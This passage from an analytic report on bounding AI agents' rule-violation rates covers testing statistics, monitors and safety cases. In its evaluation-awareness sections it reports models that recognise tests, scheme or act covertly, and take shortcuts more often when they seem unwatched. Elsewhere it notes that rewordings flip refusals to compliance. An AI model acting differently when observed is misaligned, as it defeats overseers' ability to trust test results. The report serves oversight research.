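Jing and colleagues labeled their test cases in a similar way. Three security experts judged 200 cases independently and agreed on 186. They then discussed the other 14 and reversed the majority's verdict on three of them. The company could likewise have two people judge each suspect message independently.

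Missed cases are less of a problem in a trial than they are for the company, because a trial compares two groups. If the committee recognises 60% of real cases in both groups, the relative risk stays the same on average, even if nobody knows the figure is 60%. A limit on the agent's own violation rate involves no second group, so the error doesn't cancel out. Comparing the agent with clerks would help only if the judges were equally good at spotting misleading messages from both, and Fiedler's results suggest that a model judge may not be.

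A committee also rules only on cases referred to it, so it can remove false alarms but can't find missed cases. That is why REST's staff contacted families instead of waiting for reports.

### When a judge does the blocking

For Rule A, the proof that no violation takes effect doesn't depend on how often the agent attempts one. The proof fails for Rule B if the monitor relies on a judge that sometimes misses violations. Suppose the agent tries to mislead a supplier in a share a of its messages, and the judge blocks a share s of those attempts. Misleading messages then reach suppliers at a rate of

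a(1 − s).

If a is 1 in 1,000 and s is 90%, the rate is 1 in 10,000. An agent that sends 10,000 messages a day would still mislead a supplier about once a day. This statistical claim again depends on the agent, so both a and s may change if the vendor changes the model. The check against the approved list would work as before.

For a 95% chance of no missed violations in a year of 3.65 million messages, at most 1 message in 71 million could contain one. If the system attempts a violation in 1 of every 1,000 messages (a = 1/1,000), the judge would have to catch 99.9986% of attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to plant about 213,000 violations and the judge would have to catch every one. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect systems like Codex's reviewer to provide deterministic guarantees.

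Each verdict on whether a message is misleading is also harder to check than a verdict on Rule A, which anyone can confirm by looking up the account number. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2026) that automated fact-checkers generally give a verdict without a separate justification that someone could verify, so their confident mistakes look like correct answers. A judge of the agent's messages has the same weakness if it returns only "misleading" or "not misleading".

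A judge can still add protection to a program if it can't overrule the program. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that adding a judge never increases the number of bad results accepted if each result must pass both checks. If passing either check is enough, the judge can accept bad results that the program would reject. But requiring both can block a lot of legitimate work. When Jing and colleagues added a second model reviewer to their most accurate one, it prevented one wrong approval and refused 171 legitimate requests.

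## Whether the test conditions match the conditions of use

Every bound so far assumes that the cases the company tests are like those the agent will meet later. Even a million tests scored by a perfect judge cannot reveal something the agent would do only in live use.

### What a statistical bound assumes

Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. A series of outcomes is exchangeable if every order of the same outcomes is equally probable. Suppose exactly one of 200,000 payments is a violation, and the first 190,000 payments are tests. If the series is exchangeable, the violation is equally likely to be any of the 200,000, so there is a 95% chance that it is among the tests.

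Exchangeability alone allows a kind of forecast that doesn't use a violation rate. If n tests and the next m payments together contain at least one violation, the chance that every violation falls among the m payments is at most m/(n + m). So before testing begins, the chance that the company will see n clean tests and then a violation in the next m payments is also at most m/(n + m). With 190,000 tests and a day of 10,000 payments, this upper limit is 5%.

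The earlier calculation gave a figure of 584,000 tests because it used a stricter requirement. The chance of a clean day had to be 95% even at the highest violation rate that the clean tests left plausible. The 5% here is the chance that an agent passes all the tests and then commits a violation during the day. This chance stays low for an agent with a high violation rate because the agent will probably fail a test.

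Payments are exchangeable if they are independent and share one fixed violation rate, but not if violations come in bursts, because a run of neighbouring violations is then more probable than the same number spread over the year. For a finished period, an auditor can solve this by choosing which payments to check at random, which makes the checked and unchecked payments exchangeable whatever the agent did. The auditor can't do this for next year's payments because they haven't been made yet.

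### When the mix of cases changes

An agent's violation rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in real use. If situation i makes up a share w_i of the cases and leads to a violation with probability p_i, the overall rate is

p = Σ w_i p_i.

Suppose the payment agent pays an unlisted account once in a million ordinary invoices, but once in 1,000 invoices that announce new bank details. If 1 test invoice in 1,000 announces new details, the overall error rate in the tests is about 2 in a million. Then two banks merge, many suppliers have to change accounts, and the share of invoices announcing new details rises to 5%. The error rate is now 51 in a million, about 25 times as high, although the agent has not changed.

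The company can protect itself by testing each kind of invoice separately. If u_i is an upper bound on the violation rate for kind i, and w_i is that kind's share of all invoices, the overall rate is at most Σ w_i u_i. The company can recalculate this bound whenever the mix changes, and it never exceeds the largest u_i. But each kind needs its own full set of tests. With ten kinds, each bound needs 99.5% confidence to keep the total risk of error within 5%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3. Showing that every kind's violation rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 5.3 million clean tests in total, compared with 300,000 for a single bound on the overall rate.

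Tests establish no bound for kinds of invoice they didn't include, so a cautious company would count every such invoice as a possible violation. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the share of future cases that will belong to kinds not yet seen, and credited the idea to Turing. The share is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases observed. If 40 kinds of invoice appear exactly once among 100,000 invoices, about 0.04% of later invoices will be of a new kind, or four a day. The estimate assumes that later invoices come from the same source as earlier ones, so it doesn't account for changes such as a bank merger.

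The certificate that Levy and Perl propose covers only a declared range of inputs, and that range is hard to define for language. They cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A range defined by what requests mean would include both wordings of a request, but a test might include only one.

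### Does old evidence survive a new version?

A new model can change every p_i, and some may rise while others fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Opus 5, the model it upgrades. The two were broadly comparable on the standard safety tests, but Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, also describes mixed results against the previous model. If a customer's cases fall in the categories that got worse, an update that looks neutral on average gives them a less safe agent.

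The company could count each clean test of the old version as a fraction δ of a clean test of the new one. Setting δ = 1 assumes that the update changed nothing that matters, and setting δ = 0 means starting the testing again from zero. The old tests contain no information about what δ should be.

Running both versions on the same invoices adds nothing for Rule A. Suppose they pay the same account on all of N invoices. Then, with 95% confidence, they differ on at most 3/N of such invoices, so the new version's violation rate is at most the old version's bound plus 3/N. But if those N payments went to listed accounts, they show by themselves that the new version's rate is at most 3/N. For Rule B, the comparison could save reading time if many of the messages were word for word the same, but language models seldom repeat a message exactly.

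Frequent updates therefore limit what live use can establish. If an agent makes 300,000 payments a month and gets a new model every month, its own record can never support a bound much below 1 in 100,000, and can support that bound only on the day the vendor replaces the model. The company could have the new version propose payments for real invoices while the old one still makes them. This gives a month's evidence before the change, but doesn't show how the new version reacts to the results of its own payments. The company could also pay for a fixed version, which keeps the record valid for as long as the vendor offers that version and the invoices stay similar.

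The list of invoice types, the estimates of their frequency and the evidence about the payment software still apply to the new version because they don't depend on the model. The test invoices can also be reused, unless the developer has trained the new version on them. In that case, a pass may show only that the model has learned those invoices.

### A million runs, one cause

Even if nothing changes between test and use, the runs may share a cause of failure. A million runs of one model give a million separate samples of its random draws, but only one sample of anything that stays the same throughout, such as its weights, its instructions or a forged file in the database.

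Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can understate the risk when the steps depend on the same hidden condition. In the example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in a fraction r of campaigns. The condition might be a forged letterhead that the model accepts as genuine. A two-step theft then has probability r instead of r². If r is 1 in 1,000, the true risk is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

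Testing each step from a fresh start can't reveal the error, however many tests evaluators run. Each fresh start is a new campaign with its own chance of the hidden condition, so the results look the same as those of an agent whose steps are independent. To find the error, evaluators would have to run both steps in the same campaign.

The shared cause need not be that strong. If the two steps have correlation ρ, both succeed with probability

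r² + ρr(1 − r).

If r is 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes the risk 11 times as high as r². Evaluators would find it very hard to measure a correlation that small when each step succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

Two safeguards can fail together for the same reason. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo for a system that fails only if all its components fail. If those failures can depend on each other in any way, separate tests of the components support no stronger bound than the same total number of tests of the whole system. Suppose the company tests two checkers 3,000 times each and neither misses a violation. Multiplying the two bounds would put the chance that both miss a violation at about one in a million. Without assuming independence, the company can claim a bound of only 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000.

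For causes that affect a whole day, such as a corrupted supplier file, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the number of days observed, not the number of payments. A clean year contains 3.65 million payments but only 365 days, so by the rule of three, bad days could still occur as often as about once in 122 days, or three times a year. A vendor with 1,000 customers can't multiply the days by 1,000, because the same faulty update or new style of forgery may reach all of them in the same week.

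The remedy is to vary whatever the runs might have in common, such as supplier files, dates, instructions and styles of forgery. The evidence then covers the causes that the tester thought to vary.

### Near-duplicate tests

Tests can also be too similar to one another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

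With four attempts, all five models could solve every family, so the failures were lapses, not a lack of ability. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer correctly next time, or if the question is reworded. A company that tries each test invoice once learns the agent's average performance but little about which invoices it handles reliably.

Variants also inflate the apparent size of a test. If a model answered all 544 questions correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such questions below 0.6%. But the questions come from only 136 families. If a model that can do one variant can usually do the others, the safer bound is 3/136, or 2.2%.

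The scores don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Selecting hard cases is a good way to find weaknesses, but it breaks exchangeability and overstates the failure rate, since real questions are mostly easier. Leaked questions also break exchangeability, but they lead the test to understate failures, because a model trained on them does better on the test than in use. To limit this, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them.

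### When someone else chooses the inputs

So far, the invoices have not been chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses. A thief looks for those weaknesses and sends the invoices most likely to work. In the formula for the overall rate, this puts all the weight on the situation with the highest p_i, so the earlier average no longer describes the risk.

Suppose one invoice in a billion contains wording that makes the agent pay an unlisted account half the time. This adds only 1 in 2 billion to the average rate, far below the limit of 1 in 71 million that the company needs for a year without violations. But a thief who discovers the wording and sends ten such invoices has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one payment. Random testing would need about six billion invoices for a 95% chance of producing at least one such violation.

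"The violation rate is below the limit" can therefore mean different things.

| Claim | Condition | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | Σ w_i p_i is below the limit | A random sample that follows the operational profile |
| Worst input | Every p_i is below the limit | A proof that covers all inputs, or tests of every input |
| Worst input and worst random draw | No input ever leads to a violation | A blocking claim, such as the account check for Rule A |

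A random sample with no failures shows that bad inputs are rare, not that there are none, and rarity gives little protection against someone who is searching for them. Small changes of wording, like those in the research that Levy and Perl cite, are easy to try. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, 14 rewordings would give an attacker better than even odds. Levy and Perl restrict their certificate to naturally occurring variation and state that it doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

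Companies often hire people to attack the system. If skilled attackers fail, that is good evidence that the system will withstand others with similar skill, time and tools. It doesn't bound p_i for every input, because a longer or cleverer search might still succeed. A thief who can run the same model privately may try millions of invoices without the company seeing any of them.

### Volkswagen's test mode

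The system may also act differently during a test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen diesel cars in the United States had software that detected official emissions tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognize a test. During a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road, it reduced them and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

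The laboratory test measured emissions accurately, and a thousand repetitions would have given the same result. But a car with software that lowered emissions during the test was as likely to pass as a clean car. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore about 1, so a pass did not help regulators distinguish the two. The road test did distinguish them, because the software ran the car as it would in ordinary driving.

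Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a language model might acquire a similar one without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

### How often language models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the transcript's purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

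Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. Their real transcripts came from public collections, which may be easier or harder to recognise than a company's own traffic.

Models also comment on tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, Apollo saw its highest rate yet in Meta's Muse Spark. That model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment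 honeypots", meaning situations set up to tempt a model to misbehave.

A model's internal activity may differ between tests and real use even when its answers show no sign of this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity is open to inspection. They derived a direction in each model's internal activity from 16 pairs of prompts that described the other party as either a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this direction separated test prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, on the same scale as before. But another model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of answers to test prompts. The internal measure hardly predicted which answers would contain such signs.

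The internal result calls for some caution. The test prompts came from a set of honesty questions and the real prompts from ordinary chats, so the direction may partly reflect differences in subject and style. Testers would still have a problem, though, because a model could use those same differences to recognise a test.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary recognition and hold everything else constant.

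*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages in which it reasoned that it was, and less often when they inserted such passages from other runs. The effect was clear but partial. The speaker suggested that deleting the visible reasoning might leave other traces in the model of its having recognised the test.

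A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 53% and 57%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison uses only one task because running more was expensive. The task may also look like a test without the line, in which case the effect of recognition is larger than the difference between 7% and 34%.

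Anthropic looks for the effect inside the model. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), discusses the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated safety tests, and a judge scored the signs of awareness. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that awareness had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, a customer can't tell how to correct the test results.

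It isn't obvious which way a model's awareness of being tested biases the results. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a test because it believes its actions there have no consequences. Muse Spark acted covertly in scenarios it had identified as tests, so its results could overstate how much it would act covertly in real use.

### Does this make test results worthless?

A sceptic could argue that if a system can recognise tests and breaks the rule only outside them, it will pass every test, so passing is no evidence that it follows the rule in actual use. The argument is valid, but a small calculation shows how much its conclusion depends on the assumption that the system behaves this way.

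Suppose the agent misleads a supplier with probability b when it takes a situation for real, and never does so when it suspects a test. Let u be the share of tests that it takes for real, and v the share of real cases that it takes for real. Misleading messages then occur at a rate of ub in tests and vb in use. After n clean tests, ub is at most 3/n, and since v can't be more than 1, the rate in use is at most

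3/(nu).

This is the bound for an imperfect judge, with the judge's detection sensitivity replaced by u, the fraction of tests the agent takes for real use. If u is a tenth, 300,000 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If u might be zero, the tests support no limit.

Although models still confuse many tests with real use, u could be close to zero if an agent broke the rule only when it was almost certain that a case was real. This would also make v smaller. But even if only 1 real message in 1,000 carried a sign that no test reproduced, such as a reference to an earlier delivery that the supplier had confirmed, an agent sending 10,000 messages a day would still have ten opportunities a day to break the rule.

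None of these experiments shows a model following a policy this careful. They show partial shifts, whose size varies widely between models. The argument is also weaker for some violations than for others. An agent that pays the wrong account because it misread a digit will probably misread digits in tests too. Recognising a test matters most when misbehaviour would serve a goal the agent has acquired, as a lie about competitors' prices might, and when the agent expects a tester to object. A violation of either kind in a test is still useful evidence, because it shows something the agent will do in at least some circumstances. The software that checks account numbers blocks an unlisted account whatever the agent believes.

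Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable. That was reasonable for a general claim of alignment. Testers who want to support a narrower claim can try to raise u or avoid depending on it.

### Sampling live use without notice

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen measured cars in ordinary driving. The company can do much the same by checking a random sample of the agent's messages after the agent has sent them. Selecting a message after it is sent can't affect what the agent wrote, so the agent has no sign of a test to recognise, and u is irrelevant.

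This works only if the agent can't tell beforehand which messages will be checked. If the company held back every message it meant to check, the agent might notice the delay. Like any audit, checking a sample finds harm only after it has happened. If an agent is waiting for a rare opportunity to cause harm, the sample will also show no problems until that opportunity comes.

Checking live messages for Rule B also takes a lot of reading. Suppose tests gave a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 and the company wants to know whether the live rate is five times as high. It would have to read about 6,000 live messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation at the higher rate. Finding one wouldn't be enough to show that the live rate is higher, because 6,000 messages would contain at least one violation 45% of the time at the lower rate.

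### Tests made from real traffic

Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real cases, which keep the untidiness of real requests. OpenAI did this when it had new models continue old ChatGPT conversations. The company using the agent could run a new version on last month's invoices in a copy of its systems.

The earlier messages in a replayed conversation come from another model, however. Li and colleagues found that some models' transcripts looked more like real use than others', whichever model was judging. The difference remained when they replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones from the judging model. A model tested this way might therefore notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models, which a developer can't fully do before it releases the first model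 of a new family.

An agent's surroundings are harder to imitate than its conversations. If the new version asks a supplier a question that the old one never asked, there is no recorded answer, so the tester has to invent one. Each invented answer gives the agent another chance to detect that it is being tested.

### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's internal activity could try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several groups that changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal directions associated with that awareness. If the agent misled suppliers no more often after such a change, the ordinary test results would be more credible.

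How much more credible the result becomes depends on whether the change removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues pushed four models towards the test side of their direction, and the models mentioned tests more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way had no consistent effect, but the models had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there was little to reduce. A model could also represent the difference between tests and real use in a second way that the testers haven't found. Strong changes also damage the model. At some settings, one of the four returned empty answers, which would count as not misleading anyone.

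The payment company can't run this experiment if it uses the model over the internet, because only the vendor has access to the model's internal activity. The company can read the agent's stated reasoning if the vendor provides it, but Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that it can conclude little from reasoning that doesn't mention tests. The company can still sample the messages its agent has sent.

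## Combining tests, monitors and argument in a safety case

The check on account numbers stops payments to unlisted accounts regardless of the agent's reasoning, as long as every order passes through it, its list is current and several other conditions hold. No single method can establish that all these conditions hold. A safety case therefore combines different kinds of evidence in one argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

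Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the claims, evidence and argument that make up a safety case. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them in steps that lead up to a single top claim, and each step supports a claim with evidence or with more specific claims.

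### A short case for Rule A

Suppose the company's top claim is that no payment will go to an unlisted account in the next year. The argument is that no such payment can take effect while the four premises of a monitor's guarantee are true.

| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every order reaches the bank through the payment software | The bank's record of who holds credentials; a daily comparison of the bank statement with the software's log | A second program, or a clerk, with the same credentials |
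| The software releases no order that its rule forbids | A proof of the comparison code; tests with unlisted accounts and simultaneous orders; a record of every code change | A fault outside the proof, or an update that nobody reviewed |
| The software's rule forbids everything that Rule A forbids | Review by the people who wrote Rule A | A rule that compares account numbers but ignores which bank they belong to |
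| The software's list is the approved list | Records of who changed the list; telephone calls to suppliers about new bank details | An outdated copy, or a list that the agent can edit |

The first and last rows involve mostly audit work, the second involves verifying the monitor, and the third depends on human judgement. The company can add a stopping boundary, borrowed from clinical trials, for blocked orders after launch. The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because people change the list every week and a forger needs to fool only one of them.

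All four premises have to hold, so the doubts about them add up. If each has a 1% chance of failing during the year, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 4%.

The table doesn't include the agent's clean record. That record matters only if the check is faulty, because any loss to the company then depends on the agent trying to pay an unlisted account.

### A tested channel and a channel that may be perfect

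In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how to combine two protections of this kind. The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

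In the payment company, the agent is the complex channel and the account check is the simple one. Let p_A be the probability, for a randomly chosen invoice, that the agent orders a payment to an unlisted account. Let p_B be the probability that the check is imperfect, meaning that it would release at least one forbidden order.

A violation requires the agent to give a forbidden order and the check to release it. A perfect check never would, so

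P(violation) ≤ P(agent fails and check is imperfect).

This assumes the worst about an imperfect check, namely that it releases every forbidden order. Whether the check is perfect is a fixed fact about the program, settled before the next invoice arrives. If we already know p_A, learning that the check is imperfect tells us nothing about whether the agent will fail on that invoice. The probabilities therefore multiply:

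P(violation) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000 per payment.

At that rate, the company should expect about 36 violations a year, and if they were independent, a year without any would be practically impossible. Here, though, there is a 99% chance that the check is perfect and no violations occur, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and up to about 3,650 occur. The average is the same, but the company has at least a 99% chance of a year without violations.

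Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that the probability of a program being perfect is a lower limit on the probability that it never fails, however long it runs. They consider a critical system in a car model whose cars make three billion trips in total. With a failure rate of one in a billion per trip, the chance of no failure over all those trips is only 5%, while a 99% chance that the system is perfect gives at least a 99% chance of no failure.

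Over a year, the result depends almost entirely on p_B. Reducing the agent's own violation rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would cut the worst case from 3,650 violations to about four, but would not raise the guaranteed 99%.

### How to earn the second number

Nobody can measure p_B by running the check, because a perfect program and one with a very rare fault give the same results. Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting p_B as a frequency among all the programs that a given development process might produce. The assessor then has to judge how often such a process, with such checks, leaves a fault behind.

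They consider a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without failures to be good evidence. They think probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, and chose 1 in 100 for their own example as a very conservative figure. But they write that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they have little idea what values assessors would reach in practice.

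Bertolino and Strigini find a probability of perfection above 90% plausible in two situations. In one, the program does something very simple in a few lines, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have put great effort into checking it. In the other, the claim covers only specific kinds of failure, and a proof or rigorous check rules them out. They wanted statistics on how often similar methods had missed defects in similar programs, but found that nobody was collecting them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* explores the use of operating experience from earlier, similar systems.

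By the rule of succession, we would need 98 perfect programs from the same process to estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the next one has a fault. A program with no known faults may still have one, so 98 programs with clean histories would be weaker evidence than 98 perfect ones.

The account check looks like Bertolino and Strigini's threshold program, so 1 in 100 seems reasonable for the twenty lines of code that make the comparison. But that figure should not be used as Littlewood and Rushby's number, which has to cover the channel's whole design, including the code that fetches the list, the handling of simultaneous orders and the route by which orders reach the check. In Microsoft's bank demonstration, the check for deposit accounts was correct, but other services never called it.

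A single failure disproves a claim of perfection, though not necessarily a claim about a failure rate. If final testing reveals a failure, Littlewood and Rushby hold that the developer must replace the whole channel.

Some realistic testing is still necessary. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail and that one realistic test could have revealed.

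### Faults that both channels share

The product formula treats p_A and p_B as known. In practice an assessor is unsure of both, and the same evidence can change both estimates. If the agent fails a test because its developers misunderstood the rule, the developers of the check may have misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues distinguish this dependence between beliefs from the dependence between failures, which the formula addresses, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

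Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to set aside a probability C that a shared fault makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no such fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches a limit in British nuclear guidance for claims about shared faults. With 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

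An incident in February 2005 shows how a shared fault can defeat a backup. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but its readings could trigger a warning only if both computers had failed. The control and the warning both failed because the system wrongly treated the computer in charge as working.

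Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the safety of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank, not just whether each component meets its own specification. For the payment company, that means comparing the bank statement with the approved list as well as testing the check.

The agent and the check also share the list, so an outdated copy could make both fail. Setting C at 1 in 100,000 would be hard to justify without good evidence about how the list is kept up to date. If C were 1 in 1,000, it would be 100 times the product of the two channels' failure probabilities.

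Another approach avoids C by working with confidence levels. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100,000, however the beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby quote the summary "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The 95% must be a degree of belief, and a 95% upper confidence bound from testing does not provide one by itself.

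### Why tested failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the company replaces the simple check with a second language model that also misses 1 forbidden payment in 1,000. Some invoices are harder than others for both models, so both will miss the same forbidden payment more often than the one in a million we would get by multiplying their rates.

Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that the two models fail on invoice x. Even if their failures are independent on any particular invoice, the average probability that both fail is

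p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance measures whether the two models find the same invoices difficult. Suppose 1% of invoices are forgeries that each model misjudges 10% of the time, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each model's average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Both fail on 1% of the forgeries, so the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the product.

Experiments have found such dependence between separately written programs, and Littlewood and Rushby cite them as a reason not to assume independence. A second checker can still help a great deal. If it were strong exactly where the first was weak, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying the two failure probabilities would overstate the risk. But testing each model separately can't reveal the covariance, so the company has to test the pair together.

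The problem disappears for a possibly perfect channel because whether it is perfect does not vary from invoice to invoice, and a constant has zero covariance with anything.

For Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, both the agent and the judge are fallible models. Nobody could assign the judge a meaningful chance of being perfect, so p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, is practically 1. Multiplying by p_B therefore barely lowers the failure probability given by the product formula. Any claim about the pair has to be based on their combined results.

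Imperfect layers can also reduce how often the last safeguard has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a simple shutdown system acts last. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which reduces cost and disruption. Similarly, the payment company could use a model to review unusual invoices and catch mistakes before the account check has to block them.

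### Starting from the least favourable belief

Bayesian calculations usually need a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly state a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the account check is perfect. The remaining 1 − θ could belong to any failure probability p. Write q for 1 − p. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

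(1 − θ)(q^n − q^(n+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)q^n).

A large p would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a tiny p would probably not cause one in the next m uses, so the worst value lies in between. For θ = 95% and m = 10n, it is about 0.24/n. The assessor can therefore be at least 96.4% confident that the next 10n uses will be free of failures. Under Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally probable, that confidence would be only 9%.

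Bloomfield and Rushby use this factor of ten to explain how aircraft can enter service without a billion hours of testing. If a new type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to support that year. The first year's experience then supports the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early passengers face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but argue that the practice is ethical if the first year's risk is already tolerable. The practice also requires the future to resemble the past, so after a change of model, earlier experience would no longer support the next period.

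The 95% belief in perfection suits a simple check but not an agent that draws its words at random. For the agent, the assessor could start from a belief that the violation rate is probably below some limit. Suppose that the belief is 90% for a limit of 1 in 10 million, and that the company only needs a limit of 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10 million and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 100,000. After n clean tests, confidence in the company's limit is

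0.9(1 − 10^(−7))^n / [0.9(1 − 10^(−7))^n + 0.1(1 − 10^(−5))^n].

This reaches 99% after about 242,000 clean tests.

If the company instead wanted more confidence in the original limit of 1 in 10 million, no number of clean tests would help, because the least favourable prior would put the remaining 10% of the probability just above that limit, where a clean record is practically as likely as at the limit.

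The method protects against convenient assumptions about anything the assessor left unstated, but the assessor still has to justify the starting belief. At present, it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million for a new agent.

### Three layers and three assumed numbers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered safety argument for agents. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. A user layer checks the plan against instructions and policy before the robot looks at its surroundings. An operational layer checks that current conditions allow the robot to act, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls movement, for example by limiting the force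 of the robot's arm.

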